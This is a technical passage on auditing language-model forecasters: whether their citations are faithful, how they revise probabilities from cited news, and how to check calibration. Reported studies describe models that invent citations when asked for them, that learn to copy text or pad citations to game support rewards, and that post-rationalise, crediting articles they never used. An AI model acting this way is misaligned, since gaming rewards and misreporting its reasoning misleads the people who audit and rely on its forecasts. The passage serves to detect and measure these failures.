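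Suppose that removing the vote article leaves the forecast at 45%, but replacing it with the rewritten version lowers the forecast to 15%. The model evidently uses the article. It may already have treated the vote as likely to pass, in which case the original article added no new information and the model was right not to change its forecast. The citation would then point to an article the model had used, but the rationale would still be false in saying that the vote caused the rise from 30%. If the forecast stays at 45% even with the rewritten article, the model isn't using the article, and the auditor can treat the citation as post-rationalised.

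## What changes when citations are required

The port model cited the profile of the union's president, although removing that article had no detectable effect on the forecast. It may have cited the profile only because its instructions required sources. If the auditor drops that requirement and asks only for a probability and a short explanation, the model may stop attaching unused articles to an answer it has already reached. It may also read the articles less carefully.

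### What a requirement can improve

A model that must cite a passage for every statement has to look for one, so it may rely more on the articles and less on memory. The requirement also makes checking faster, even if the citations are unfaithful. With a citation, the auditor could find the error about the 90% vote by opening one article instead of searching all three.

The evidence that citing improves answers is thin. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) compares models' answers to questions about long documents with and without citations. GPT-4o graded the answers with any citations removed. The fairest comparison is between two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same questions and answers, one with the citations and one without. The citing model scored 69.6 and the other 67.6, and more than half of that gap comes from one set of government reports. An ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct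 gained much more when it cited sources, rising from 60.2 to 71.7. In both comparisons, though, the scores without citations come from an earlier paper, so a different setup may explain part of the gain.

*MCite-RL* (2026) trained a model that answers from retrieved images and text, and reports better results when the training rewarded citations. With that reward, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next words, also fell further. The paper describes this as a sign of more confident and robust output. For a forecaster, more confidence is an improvement only if accuracy also rises. If the port model's answers used to vary between 40% and 50% and are now always 45%, they are more consistent but no closer to the warranted 56%.

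### How a requirement can backfire

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of a citation request. It tested twelve open models, nine of them further trained to act as assistants, on 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. The models had no sources to consult, and a third of the questions had no correct citation. When the nine assistants got only the question, an estimated 34% of their answers contained at least one invented reference. The share rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. It was 45% when the prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the rise.

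These figures include a correction to the checking procedure. Under the originally registered procedure, the request raised the share from 32% to 57%, which is still a large effect. An answer with more references also has more chances to contain a false one, and adjusting for the number of references shrank the effect considerably but didn't remove it. Naboulsi adds that the models may just have been following instructions. When told that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, they cited something in 32% of all answers, compared with 68% for the plain question. A citation requirement should therefore let the model write that it has no source for a statement.

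The port model has three real articles in its prompt, so it doesn't need to invent any. But it can satisfy the requirement just as well by citing a real article that it never used.

Requiring citations may also change which evidence the model considers. News articles report votes and quarrels but seldom mention how often such disputes end in a strike. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes the training of a research agent with a citation reward that could have this effect. A judge gives a cited claim 1 point if its sources fully support it, half a point if they partly support it, and 0 otherwise. An uncited claim gets 1 point if the judge thinks it needs no citation, and 0 otherwise.

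Suppose the port model writes "The dockworkers have authorised a strike", with a correct citation, and "About 30% of disputes at this port end in a strike", which no article states. The claims average half a point. Deleting the second sentence raises the average to 1, although that sentence was the starting point of the whole forecast. (The agent's training also rewarded other qualities of its reports, which may offset this.)

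Grading by reputation and appearance carries a similar risk. Yang and colleagues had a model judge grade the rationales in Prophet Arena partly on their sources. High marks require reliable sources with a very clear connection to the rationale, and a forecast loses marks if its sources seem to have had no real impact on the prediction. The judge sees only the text, so a fluent post-rationalisation can pass. This is harder on another part of the rubric, where the top mark requires every probability to follow mathematically from the stated evidence and weights.

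News can push small models away from base rates. The basic system that Lu and Zhang tested scored much better without news (a Brier score of 0.159) than with ordinary news (0.250). The articles raised its average forecast from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the questions resolved "yes". Even the version that stressed base rates scored 0.184, worse than with no news. Karkar and Chopra blame similar losses on rumours, recency bias and misread terms.

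Neither study compared forecasts with and without a citation requirement, so they don't show that requiring citations makes the problem worse. It is also unclear whether asking for base rates would fix it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a plain forecasting prompt on four models from 2024, with no news supplied. Asking for the historical frequency of similar events first improved the Brier score by 0.011, but the gain was not statistically significant. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030, which was significant even after correction for the number of prompts.

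### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A system can produce each citation together with its statement, or it can write the answer first and add the citations in a separate step. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for nearly every method. They tried plain prompting, models fine-tuned for citation, retrieval, and two more elaborate methods. The retrieval versions are the most alike apart from the order:

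| Dataset | Precision, citing while writing | Precision, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 42% | 44% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16% | 10% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 78% | 72% | 70% | 75% |

Coverage is the share of the correct citations that appear in the response. Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off, in which citing after writing gives higher coverage but lower precision than citing while writing. In the table, citing afterwards does have higher coverage, though barely for the scientific papers, but it is less precise on only two of the datasets.

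The clearest example of the trade-off between precision and coverage comes from two elaborate methods tested on FEVER. The first, which reasons step by step and cites as it writes, had 100% precision but only 27% coverage. The second, which repeatedly searches for evidence and attaches it afterwards, had 83% precision and 74% coverage. On ALCE, the second method scored higher on both measures, with 63% precision against 24% and 75% coverage against 37%.

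Some of the numbers are hard to interpret. The paper defines recall in almost the same words as coverage, yet the step-by-step method has a recall of 88% on FEVER and a coverage of 27%. The paper also calls retrieval the main source of improvement on every dataset, but on ALCE the precision of citing afterwards fell from 100% without retrieval to 44% with it. Two human annotators preferred citing afterwards. They found every claim properly backed in 78% of those answers, compared with 69% for citing while writing, and invented or out-of-collection citations in 37%, compared with 41%. These averages mix different methods, so they don't isolate the effect of when citations are added. The paper recommends citing afterwards for high-stakes uses.

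Whether a model cites a source alongside its forecast or adds the citation later doesn't show whether it used the source. The model may have reached 45% before it wrote a word, even if a citation appears in the same sentence. Sarfati and colleagues found that a forecaster's confidence hardly changed when it had no chance to reason in writing. A citation added in a second pass can also be faithful. If the vote article was in the prompt from the start and raised the forecast, citing it later still identifies the right cause.

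It matters more when the model received the article. If a system writes its forecast first and then searches for support, the articles it finds can have shaped the forecast only through what the model remembers from training. Of the 126 approaches using outside sources that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 18% search after writing. Even when the model receives the articles first, the auditor has to remove them one at a time to see whether they affected the forecast.

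### Rewarding citations whose removal changes the answer

Training usually rewards correct answers or well-supported statements. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers did not measurably change citation faithfulness in the agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested.

Models can also exploit rewards for support. A sentence copied from an article is always supported by that article, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models learn to copy when the reward is the share of supported sentences. A rationale made of three copied sentences would earn the full reward without giving any reason for 45%. Penalties for copying only led the models to other shortcuts, so the paper proposes rewarding only sentences that the model writes itself. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) limits the number of searches to prevent another shortcut, in which a model could cite many results for each claim until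 one happened to support it.

Chuang and colleagues built a reward that comes closer to reliance. For a statement *r*, let *C* be all the text in the prompt and *E* the sentences that the model cites. The reward adds the fall in the statement's log probability when the cited sentences are missing to the change when only they remain:

$$\bigl[\log p(r\mid C)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E)\bigr]+\bigl[\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C)\bigr]=\log\frac{p(r\mid E)}{p(r\mid C\setminus E)}$$

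Suppose the port model's sentence about the vote has a probability of 25% with the vote article alone and 1% with only the other two articles. The reward for citing the vote article is log(0.25/0.01), or about 3.2. The reward for citing the profile instead would be negative, because the sentence is less probable with the profile alone than with the vote article and the third article.

They applied this to a model already trained to cite. For each statement, the model generated ten sets of citations and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised the average citation F1, a score combining precision and recall, from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the better citations instead raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. Answer quality hardly changed.

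Longer citations also tend to score higher on this reward, which gives the model a shortcut. Chuang and colleagues padded the shorter citations in the training examples with random neighbouring sentences, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad. Without padding, F1 on one dataset fell to 60.5, below the untrained model's 64.1, and the model's citations were almost 50% longer than when it was trained with padding.

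The 5.3-point gain is in how well the citations support the text, as judged by GPT-4o. The evaluation didn't test whether the trained model relied more on what it cited, for instance by planting the model's own words in an irrelevant passage. The reward also depends on the probability of a sentence, not on the forecast. Without the profile, the port model would be very unlikely to write that the union went on strike ten years ago, so citing the profile for that sentence would earn a high reward even though the forecast stays at 45%. To train faithful revisions, a developer would have to reward the model for crediting articles whose removal changes the forecast's log odds. The results of *SelfCite* don't indicate how well that would work.

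### Whether a citation makes a claim more persuasive

Some systems keep the old rationale in the prompt for the next forecast, so the model reads its own cited claims. If a citation alone makes a claim more credible, an early mistake could become harder to correct.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims, with and without an author, venue and year attached. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each response was wrong. An invented reference raised the error rate on true claims in every model, by 3 to 22 percentage points. If references made the models more trusting, that error rate should have fallen.

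Adding an invented reference to false claims lowered the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini by about 7 to 14 points. It raised those of two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini by up to 5 points, and didn't clearly change DeepSeek V3.2's. The first three models seem to have become less likely to accept claims, whether true or false, though Khurana and colleagues interpret the results as deference to authority. The judge's prompt also included details of the source, so the judge may have counted some answers as wrong for repeating an invented reference. The prestige of the venue made almost no difference, much as publisher labels didn't affect the forecasts in Lu and Zhang's test.

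An explicit endorsement may have a stronger effect than a bare reference. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell further when a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer than when a user did, at least in the models in its main comparison. An auditor can add the "verified source" label to the article on the port's vote without changing the article's text. If the forecast rises from 45% to 55%, the label has had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

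### An experiment on revised probabilities

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomises whether a model must cite evidence when it revises a probability. Naboulsi varied the request but did not use sources or probabilities. Schoenegger and colleagues varied the prompt for forecasts but supplied no articles. Judging by their names, none of the prompts included a request for citations.

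An experiment on the effect of requiring citations needs two instructions. One asks for an explanation with citations, and the other asks for an equally long explanation, with no mention of sources. The model answers each question under both instructions, in random order and in a fresh conversation each time, first with all the articles and then with each article removed in turn. Because the questions are the same under every condition, differences in their difficulty cancel out.

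The researchers should fix four outcomes before they start:

1. *Silent influence.* Removing an article moves the average forecast by more than 5 points, and does so again in the same direction in a fresh batch of runs, but the rationale doesn't credit the article.
2. *Empty credit.* The rationale credits an article whose removal has no detectable effect.
3. *Size.* The revision is a certain share of the warranted movement, under a standard chosen in advance.
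4. *Accuracy.* The forecasts receive Brier scores once the questions resolve.

Someone should strip the citation marks from each rationale before a reader who hasn't seen the forecasts decides which articles it credits. Measuring word overlap would favour the citation instruction, because removing a cited article also removes its citation. The second outcome guards against a model that avoids silent influence by crediting every article it has read.

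The mediator article shows why the forecasts matter as well as the explanations. These are two possible results of adding the requirement:

| Instruction | Forecast with the mediator article | Forecast without it | Rationales that credit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 45% | 54% | 0 of 10 |
| Citations required, result A | 45% | 54% | 8 of 10 |
| Citations required, result B | 53% | 54% | 0 of 10 |

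Silent influence disappears in both results. In result A, the model discloses an influence it previously left out, while in result B it has stopped using the article. The forecast in result B is closer to the warranted 56%, but only because ignoring the mediator happens to offset the model's weak response to the vote.

The number of removals needed depends on the effect the researchers hope to detect. Suppose that silent influence falls from the 23% that Sarfati and colleagues reported to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, treating the two arms as independent samples, the number of influential removals per arm is

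$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\times0.19\times0.81}+0.84\sqrt{0.23\times0.77+0.15\times0.85}\right)^2}{0.08^2}\approx 376$$

where 0.19 is the average of the two rates. Removals from the same question tend to resemble one another, which raises the number. With two influential removals per question and a correlation of 0.2 between them, it rises by a fifth, to about 450. If 35% of removals are influential and questions have 3.7 articles on average, as in Sarfati and colleagues' data, this takes about 350 questions. If most of those influential removals were chance, as the noise calculation suggested they might be, only about 14% would survive the repeat test and the experiment would need nearly 900. A pilot should also measure the 23% again, since it may change once the chance cases are gone.

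Counting only influential removals can mislead, because the citation requirement can change which removals are influential. Suppose that 100 articles influence the forecasts under the plain instruction, 23 of them silently. The requirement leaves these as they are but makes the model rely on 53 more articles, all of which it credits. Silent influence then falls from 23% to 15% (23 of 153), although the model still doesn't credit any of the original 23. The researchers should therefore also report silent influences as a share of all removals, which would not change in this case.

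The researchers could also test whether requiring citations makes the model favour quotable news over base rates. They would tell the model that either 10% or 30% of past disputes at the port ended in a strike, and put the figure either in an article the model can cite or in the question itself. With the news unchanged, moving the base rate from 10% to 30% should raise the log odds of the forecast by 1.35, wherever the figure appears. Suppose that under the citation instruction the log odds rise by 1.2 when the figure is in an article and by 0.6 when it is in the question, and that without the instruction this gap disappears. The requirement would then have made the model discount the base rate because it had no article to cite for it.

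## Procedures for revising a probability from cited evidence

A model asked for a forecast and a cited explanation can settle on a probability, such as 45%, and choose its citations afterwards. Some forecasting systems make this harder by splitting the work into steps. They fix the starting probability, record what each source adds, and in some cases compute the new probability with a formula instead of asking the model for it. An auditor can then check the output of each step, but the forecasts are sometimes less accurate.

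### Where the starting probability comes from

The port model's 30% was its own first answer, so an auditor can't easily tell what it was based on. A prediction market supplies a starting probability that the model didn't produce. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called *market-conditioned prompting*. The prompt contains the market price, an explanation that the price reflects traders' collective expectations, and some text. The model is instructed to judge in light of the text whether the price is too high, too low or fair, and then to give its own probability, leaning towards the price when uncertain.

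The test used 856 contracts from the exchange Kalshi on whether a company would say a certain word, such as "tariff", in its next earnings call. GPT-5.1 received each contract's price from a week before the call, the transcript of the previous quarter's call and up to 100 news items.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Text without the price | 0.199 |
| Text and price, no instruction to revise the price | 0.167 |
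| Market-conditioned prompting | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% market-conditioned forecast | 0.139 |

The instruction improved the revised forecasts considerably, but they were still worse than the prices they started from. In 70 cases the price and the forecast fell on opposite sides of 50%, and the price was closer to the outcome in 42 of them. The forecast was closer more often only where the price was between 50% and 70%, in 22 of 38 cases, which could easily be luck. Kim and colleagues conclude from the mixture in the last row that models can add value even to efficient markets, but a gain of 0.001 without a significance test is weak evidence for that. All of the text was already public when the researchers recorded the price, so a revision was justified only where traders had missed something.

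This method lets an auditor calculate, from the price and the model's answer, how strong the model took the evidence to be. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the price is 45% and the model answers 80%. That multiplies the odds by 4.9, and a reader can ask whether a transcript and some headlines justify so large a change. Averaging the answer with the price obscures this, because it turns the 80% into 55.5%, which implies a ratio of only 1.5, while the explanation still supports 80%. A system that averages its forecasts with the price should therefore publish both the model's answer and the average.

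Most questions have no market. For these, *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) computes the starting probability from past data if there is a reliable numerical history. Otherwise it usually asks a model for a base rate in a call that contains no evidence, because a model that had already read the articles would count them twice. The starting probability mattered more than any other part of the system. On a subset of 60 tasks, removing it worsened the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.281, while a model that read everything and answered directly scored 0.269.

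### A running record of the evidence

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a system that keeps notes while it searches. The notes contain a probability, a confidence level, short summaries of the evidence for and against, and a list of open questions. The model updates the notes after each search. It must cite the search result behind each piece of evidence and explain why the probability changed. It submits a forecast after at most ten steps, and the system averages the forecasts from five independent runs.

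An auditor can then examine a series of small revisions, each next to the search that came before it. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run the probability dropped from 50% to 5% after a first search, on the ground that attempts at renaming usually fail. It jumped to 65% when the model learned of the president's executive order and of a changed label on Google Maps, stayed there for seven steps, and fell to 28% on submission. (The site did not make the change. The average of the five runs was 57%.)

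The jump from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds by 35, which is a lot for an order that doesn't bind a private website. The final fall divides the odds by 4.8. The last search had found that WorldAtlas uses static map images, but Murphy attributes the fall to the model combining two concerns it already had. We can't tell from the notes which explanation is right, because the model writes its reasons together with the number.

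Murphy measured each component's contribution by removing the components one at a time and comparing the results on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Half the questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites and resemble the port question. The other half asked about data series, such as whether a share price would rise. The scores use the *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50. The system with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no access to market prices scored 77.1 on the market questions and 61.8 on the data questions.

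| Change to the system | Market questions | Data questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search and no other tools | −9.2 | −2.0 |
| No web search | −8.4 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| All searches at once, then one forecast | +1.7 (not significant) | −9.2 |
| No notes | −2.5 | −3.6 |

Averaged over both halves, removing the notes worsened the score by 3.0 points and removing web search worsened it by 4.6, and Murphy calls the notes almost as important as search. But on the market questions, search mattered more than three times as much as the notes, and searching step by step had no measurable benefit. The prompt for the version without notes also omits an instruction to begin with a base rate, which may account for part of the loss. According to the conference abstract of *Agentic Forecasting*, the importance of each component also depends on the underlying model and on whether the system sees a market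 price.

With market prices, base rates and recalibration, the full system scored 73.3 overall, compared with 69.9 for a baseline that repeats the market price or a historical base rate. Its lead on the market questions alone was 2.3 points, which is within the range of chance. (An earlier version of the paper gave 3.7 points and called the difference significant.)

These results concern accuracy and don't show that the evidence in the notes moved the probability. Murphy says that the system only resembles Bayesian updating. The model also sees its previous probability each time it revises, and Kumaran and colleagues found that a model was much less likely to change its earlier answer when it could see that answer.

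### Letting a formula make the revision

Murphy also tested a version in which Bayes' theorem makes the revision. The model never states a new probability. It reads the results of a search in two separate calls, one of which tells it to assume that the answer to the question is "yes" and the other that it is "no". In each call it rates from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if that were so. The two ratings, *r*(yes) and *r*(no), give a log likelihood ratio λ for each search, and a formula adds these up:

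$$\lambda_t=\log\frac{r_t(\text{yes})+0.5}{r_t(\text{no})+0.5},\qquad \operatorname{logit} b_T=\operatorname{logit} b_0+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t$$

Here *b*₀ is the starting probability, *b*_T is the final one, and logit means log odds. The added 0.5 prevents a rating of 0 from producing an infinite ratio and caps the ratio from any single search at 21. The factor α is a discount for overlapping evidence. Murphy considers typicality easier for a model to judge than probability. Asking directly for the log ratio gave inflated answers that often had the wrong sign.

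Suppose a model rates the port articles in line with the frequencies, giving the strike vote 7 for a strike and 2 for a settlement, and the mediator 4 and 6. The ratios are then 3 and 0.69, and without a discount the forecast goes from 30% to 47%. With an α of 0.35, the value that worked best in Murphy's test, it reaches only 36%. The formula discounts two different facts as heavily as it would discount copies of one report. (For three exact copies, the right value would be one third.)

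Murphy compared the two methods on 80 questions by replaying the same search results through both. Converted back to Brier scores, the results were 0.136 for the starting probability alone, 0.117 for the best version of the formula, and 0.088 for the model's own revisions. The formula therefore achieved about two fifths of the improvement that the model's own revisions did. Murphy chose α by trying different values on the same 80 questions and acknowledges that these are not held-out results. That choice favours the formula, so it can't explain why the formula scored worse than the model's own revisions. The formula may have scored worse because its ratings came from Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model than the Gemini 3.1 Pro used in most of the paper's experiments with the full system.

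The best values of α also indicate how useful the ratings were. When the rater was given the full search results but nothing about earlier evidence, the best value was 0.05, so the formula worked best when it gave the ratings almost no weight. When the rater was also given a summary of the evidence found so far, the best value was 0.35. Without that summary, a rater will probably count some of the earlier evidence again. But 80 questions were too few to establish that the summary improved the forecasts.

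### Rating each source alone

In LEAP, the model acting as rater sees only the question and one piece of evidence, without other sources or the running forecast. It chooses only a label, such as "strong support", which a fixed table converts into numbers. On questions where several options can be true, strong support for an option means the evidence has a probability of 0.85 if the option is true and 0.15 if it is false, a ratio of 5.7. The scale is coarse. Before LEAP's adjustments for reliability and type of source, a vote labelled strong support would raise the port forecast from 30% to 71%, and a mediator labelled strong opposition would bring it back to 30%.

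The rater reads each article without the others, so it can't detect when two of them repeat the same report. It therefore also returns a short key that names the underlying source, and the software keeps one item per key. On the 60-task subset, this reduced the average number of items from 5.1 to 4.4 and the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16 points to 9. The keys don't help when different facts bear on each other, so separate ratings for the vote and the mediator would still give 50% instead of 56%.

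If a formula computes the forecast from the cited sources, an auditor can delete a source and recompute the forecast without calling the model again, so random variation between model calls doesn't affect the result. Chen and colleagues did this for a forecast that gave Georgia an 80% chance of winning a rugby championship and found that the tournament's official page accounted for 36 of the 80 percentage points.

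The most detailed example of LEAP, a forecast of Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026, appears to contain an error. The starting distribution, based on the seven latest daily highs, was centred on $250.74. The first piece of evidence was the previous day's high, also $250.74. The formula treated this as new information and gave it about a fifth of the total weight, although the starting distribution apparently already included it. The source keys couldn't reveal the overlap because they are used only to compare pieces of evidence with one another. LEAP predicted $250.16, slightly further from the actual $249.41 than the $249.00 that the model gave after reading everything at once. The repeated figure would have been much harder to spot in a paragraph of prose.

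The main evaluation of LEAP covered 347 tasks, of which only 157 were forecasts. The rest were research puzzles, most of which the team had turned into multiple-choice questions. Compared with a single prompt containing the same evidence, LEAP raised accuracy for all five models by about 2 to 8 percentage points and improved the Brier score for three. On the 60-task subset, which used only GPT-5.4 mini, LEAP's Brier score was 0.206, compared with 0.250 for a baseline that had the same starting probability and used about as many tokens.

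This seems to contradict Murphy, whose formula did worse than the model's own revisions, but the two papers used different baselines. LEAP was compared with a model that read all the evidence in one prompt, while Murphy's formula was compared with a model that had kept notes and revised its forecast after each search. Neither paper tests the two systems against each other. *PRISM* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way to LEAP. Language models only extract factors from news, and a separate probabilistic step makes the prediction.

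### The port forecast as a ledger

An auditor can build this kind of record for the port forecast by hand, with one row for each source.

| Source | Claim | Ratio by itself | Overlap | Ratio used | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate | | | | | 30% |
| Vote article | The dockworkers have authorised a strike | 3.5 | None | 3.5 | 60% |
| Mediator article | Both sides have accepted a mediator | 0.67 | With the vote | 0.86 | 56% |
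| Profile of the president | The union went on strike ten years ago | 1 | With the earlier estimate | 1 | 56% |
| Model's stated estimate | | | | | 45% |

The ratio of 0.86 uses only disputes with a strike vote. Among these, 30 of the 70 that ended in a strike had a mediator (43%), compared with 10 of the 20 that settled (50%). So a mediator is weaker evidence against a strike once members have voted to strike. A second newspaper's report of the vote would get its own row, with a ratio of 3.5 by itself and 1 after allowing for its overlap with the first report.

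The order of the rows affects how much of the change in probability is attributed to each source. If the mediator article came first, it would have a ratio of 0.67 and the vote would have 4.5, though the final probability would still be 56%. The auditor should set the order in advance, for example by publication date.

The ledger's total and the model's stated estimate differ by 11 points, or 0.45 in log odds. To find the source of the gap, the auditor can remove one article at a time from the ledger and from the model's prompt, then compare the effects. The vote article raises the ledger's total by 1.50 in log odds, from 22%, but raises the model's forecast by only 1.01. The mediator article lowers the total by 0.15 and the forecast by 0.36. So the model gave the vote too little weight and the mediator too much, and both errors lowered its forecast.

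### Ratios chosen to fit a total

A model that fills in the ledger itself can easily close the gap between the ledger's total and its stated estimate. To justify 45%, it needs ratios that multiply to 1.9, such as 2.2 for the vote and 0.87 for the mediator. Both look reasonable, but if the model chose them to reach 45%, the ledger is just another post-rationalisation.

Hiding the running probability from the rating step makes it harder for the model to choose a ratio that produces a particular forecast. If the forecast is 30%, for example, a rater that sees neither that number nor the other articles' scores can't calculate which ratio would raise it to 45%. LEAP hides everything except the article. Murphy gives the rater the summary of earlier evidence with the probability removed. Rating "yes" and "no" in separate calls and using labels with fixed values also help, because they give the model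 less control over the final ratio.

But the summary can still reveal the forecast. In Murphy's example, from a question about a share price, the probability field is gone but one line still reads "Trend analysis gives combined estimate of 0.41". Sorting the evidence into "for" and "against" may also reveal which way the forecast leans. LEAP avoids both problems, but its rater can't take into account what earlier articles have already established.

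Even complete isolation doesn't remove a preference the model brings to the question. If it expects a strike as soon as it reads about a port dispute, it may rate any news about the union as typical of a strike, even if it hasn't seen a running total.

An auditor can test for both kinds of influence. In one test, the rater gets the same article twice, once with a summary that gives the probability as 10% and once with a summary that gives it as 80%. The ratings should differ by no more than the noise floor. (Every version Murphy compared had the probability removed, so the results don't show how much removing it helped.) In the other test, the auditor changes the question to "Will the dispute end without a strike?", and the ratings for "yes" and "no" should swap.

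The system's designers can also steer the total by choosing the starting probability, the rules for grouping articles or the size of the discount. They should fix these choices before they see any results. Chen and colleagues report that they set their conversion tables before the final evaluation and didn't adjust them for individual tasks or models.

The operator still has to decide whether to publish the ledger's 56% or the model's 45%. The papers don't settle which kind of number is more accurate, so the choice should depend on how each has performed on resolved questions. Readers should see both numbers, whichever one is the forecast. If the forecast is 45%, the ledger needs a final row for the fall of 0.45 in log odds that none of the sources explains. The rater should not be able to revise its ratios after seeing that row, because it could then attribute the unexplained fall to the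 sources.

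## Checking the calibration of the revised probabilities

Suppose the port model has forecast 100 disputes in which the workers voted to strike and both sides accepted a mediator. Each time, it raised its probability of a strike from 30% to 45% after reading the articles. By the deadlines, 56 of the disputes have ended in a strike. The auditor can now compare both probabilities with the 56% strike rate, which a single dispute could not provide.

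### What 100 outcomes can show

These are the Brier scores for giving all 100 disputes the same probability:

| Probability | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (earlier estimate) | 0.56 × 0.70² + 0.44 × 0.30² | 0.314 |
| 45% (revised estimate) | 0.56 × 0.55² + 0.44 × 0.45² | 0.259 |
| 56% (observed frequency) | 0.56 × 0.44² + 0.44 × 0.56² | 0.246 |

The revision clearly helped, since the improvement is 3.7 times its standard error, but it was too small. The lowest Brier score any single probability could have achieved was 0.246, at 56%. Any other probability adds its squared distance from 56% to that score. This excess was 0.068 at 30% and 0.012 at 45%, so the revision removed about four fifths of the avoidable error even though the model moved only 59% as far as it should have. An auditor who saw only the improvement in the Brier score could easily conclude that the model revises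 well.

The evidence that 45% was too low is weaker. With 100 independent disputes, the observed share has a standard error of 5 points, so 56% is 2.2 standard errors above 45%. With 14 strikes in 25 disputes, also 56%, the gap would be only 1.1 standard errors. The auditor needs only about 80 disputes to show that 45% is too low, compared with the 310 or so calculated earlier to show that 56% scores better than 45%, because the auditor doesn't have to prove that a particular alternative is better. If 40 of the disputes belong to one national campaign, they may all end the same way, and the auditor then needs many more disputes.

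### Reliability tables and expected calibration error

Real forecasts take many values, so researchers sort them into bands and compare the average forecast in each band with the share of events that happened. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) has such a *reliability table* for a model that estimated its own chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis:

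| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band:

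$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_b-\bar o_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in band *b*, $\bar p_b$ is their average and $\bar o_b$ is the share of events that happened. For the conjectures, the error is 0.51. The average forecast was too high in every band, so the error is the difference between the overall average forecast of 62% and the success rate of 10%. The forecasts still contained some information, because a solved conjecture had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one 71% of the time.

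Chance alone produces gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the ECE formula counts gaps in either direction as error. If a perfectly calibrated model makes forecasts spread evenly over ten bands, its ECE will average about 0.10 with 100 forecasts and about 0.03 with 1,000. An auditor can estimate the error due to chance for a real set of forecasts by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities and computing the ECE each time.

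The choice of bands also affects the calibration curve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses ten bands of equal width, while *Do Your Own Research* (2026) puts an equal number of forecasts in each of ten bands. Equal widths can leave some bands nearly empty. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Claude's calibration curve has a spike between 50% and 60% that comes from three questions, all of which resolved "yes".

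### Grouping by both estimates

A reliability table of revised estimates can fail to show that a model always revises too little. Suppose the port model also forecast 100 disputes, starting each at 60% and lowering it to 45% after reassuring news. If it again made 59% of the warranted revision, it should have lowered each estimate to 35%.

| Earlier estimate | Revised estimate | Disputes | Strikes | Share |
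|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 100 | 56 | 56% |
| 60% | 45% | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Both groups | 45% | 200 | 91 | 45.5% |

The last row looks almost perfectly calibrated because the two errors cancel. Only the separate rows show that the model revised its probabilities too little in response to both kinds of news.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses a standard decomposition of the Brier score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which would record this failure as low resolution. Reliability is the squared calibration error, resolution measures how far the outcome rate for each forecast value lies from the overall rate, and uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. For the 200 disputes, reliability is almost zero, and so is resolution, because every forecast is 45%. Forecasts of 56% and 35% would have lowered the score from 0.248 to 0.237,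 entirely through better resolution. An auditor who reports only reliability can therefore miss the under-reaction.

The separate rows can also mislead if the starting estimates were wrong. Suppose 56% of the disputes that the model starts at 30% end in a strike, whatever the articles contain. The error is then in the starting estimate, not the revision. To check for this, the auditor needs all the disputes that started at 30%, including those without the vote and the mediator. If the starting estimate was sound, about 30% of them will have ended in a strike.

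### Good numbers with invented sources

Good calibration doesn't show that a model's explanation is faithful. A system that gave 56% for each of the first 100 disputes and cited articles that don't exist would have a Brier score of 0.246. A model that gave 45% for each and honestly explained how it reached that figure would score 0.259, so a ranking by Brier score would put the system with the invented sources first.

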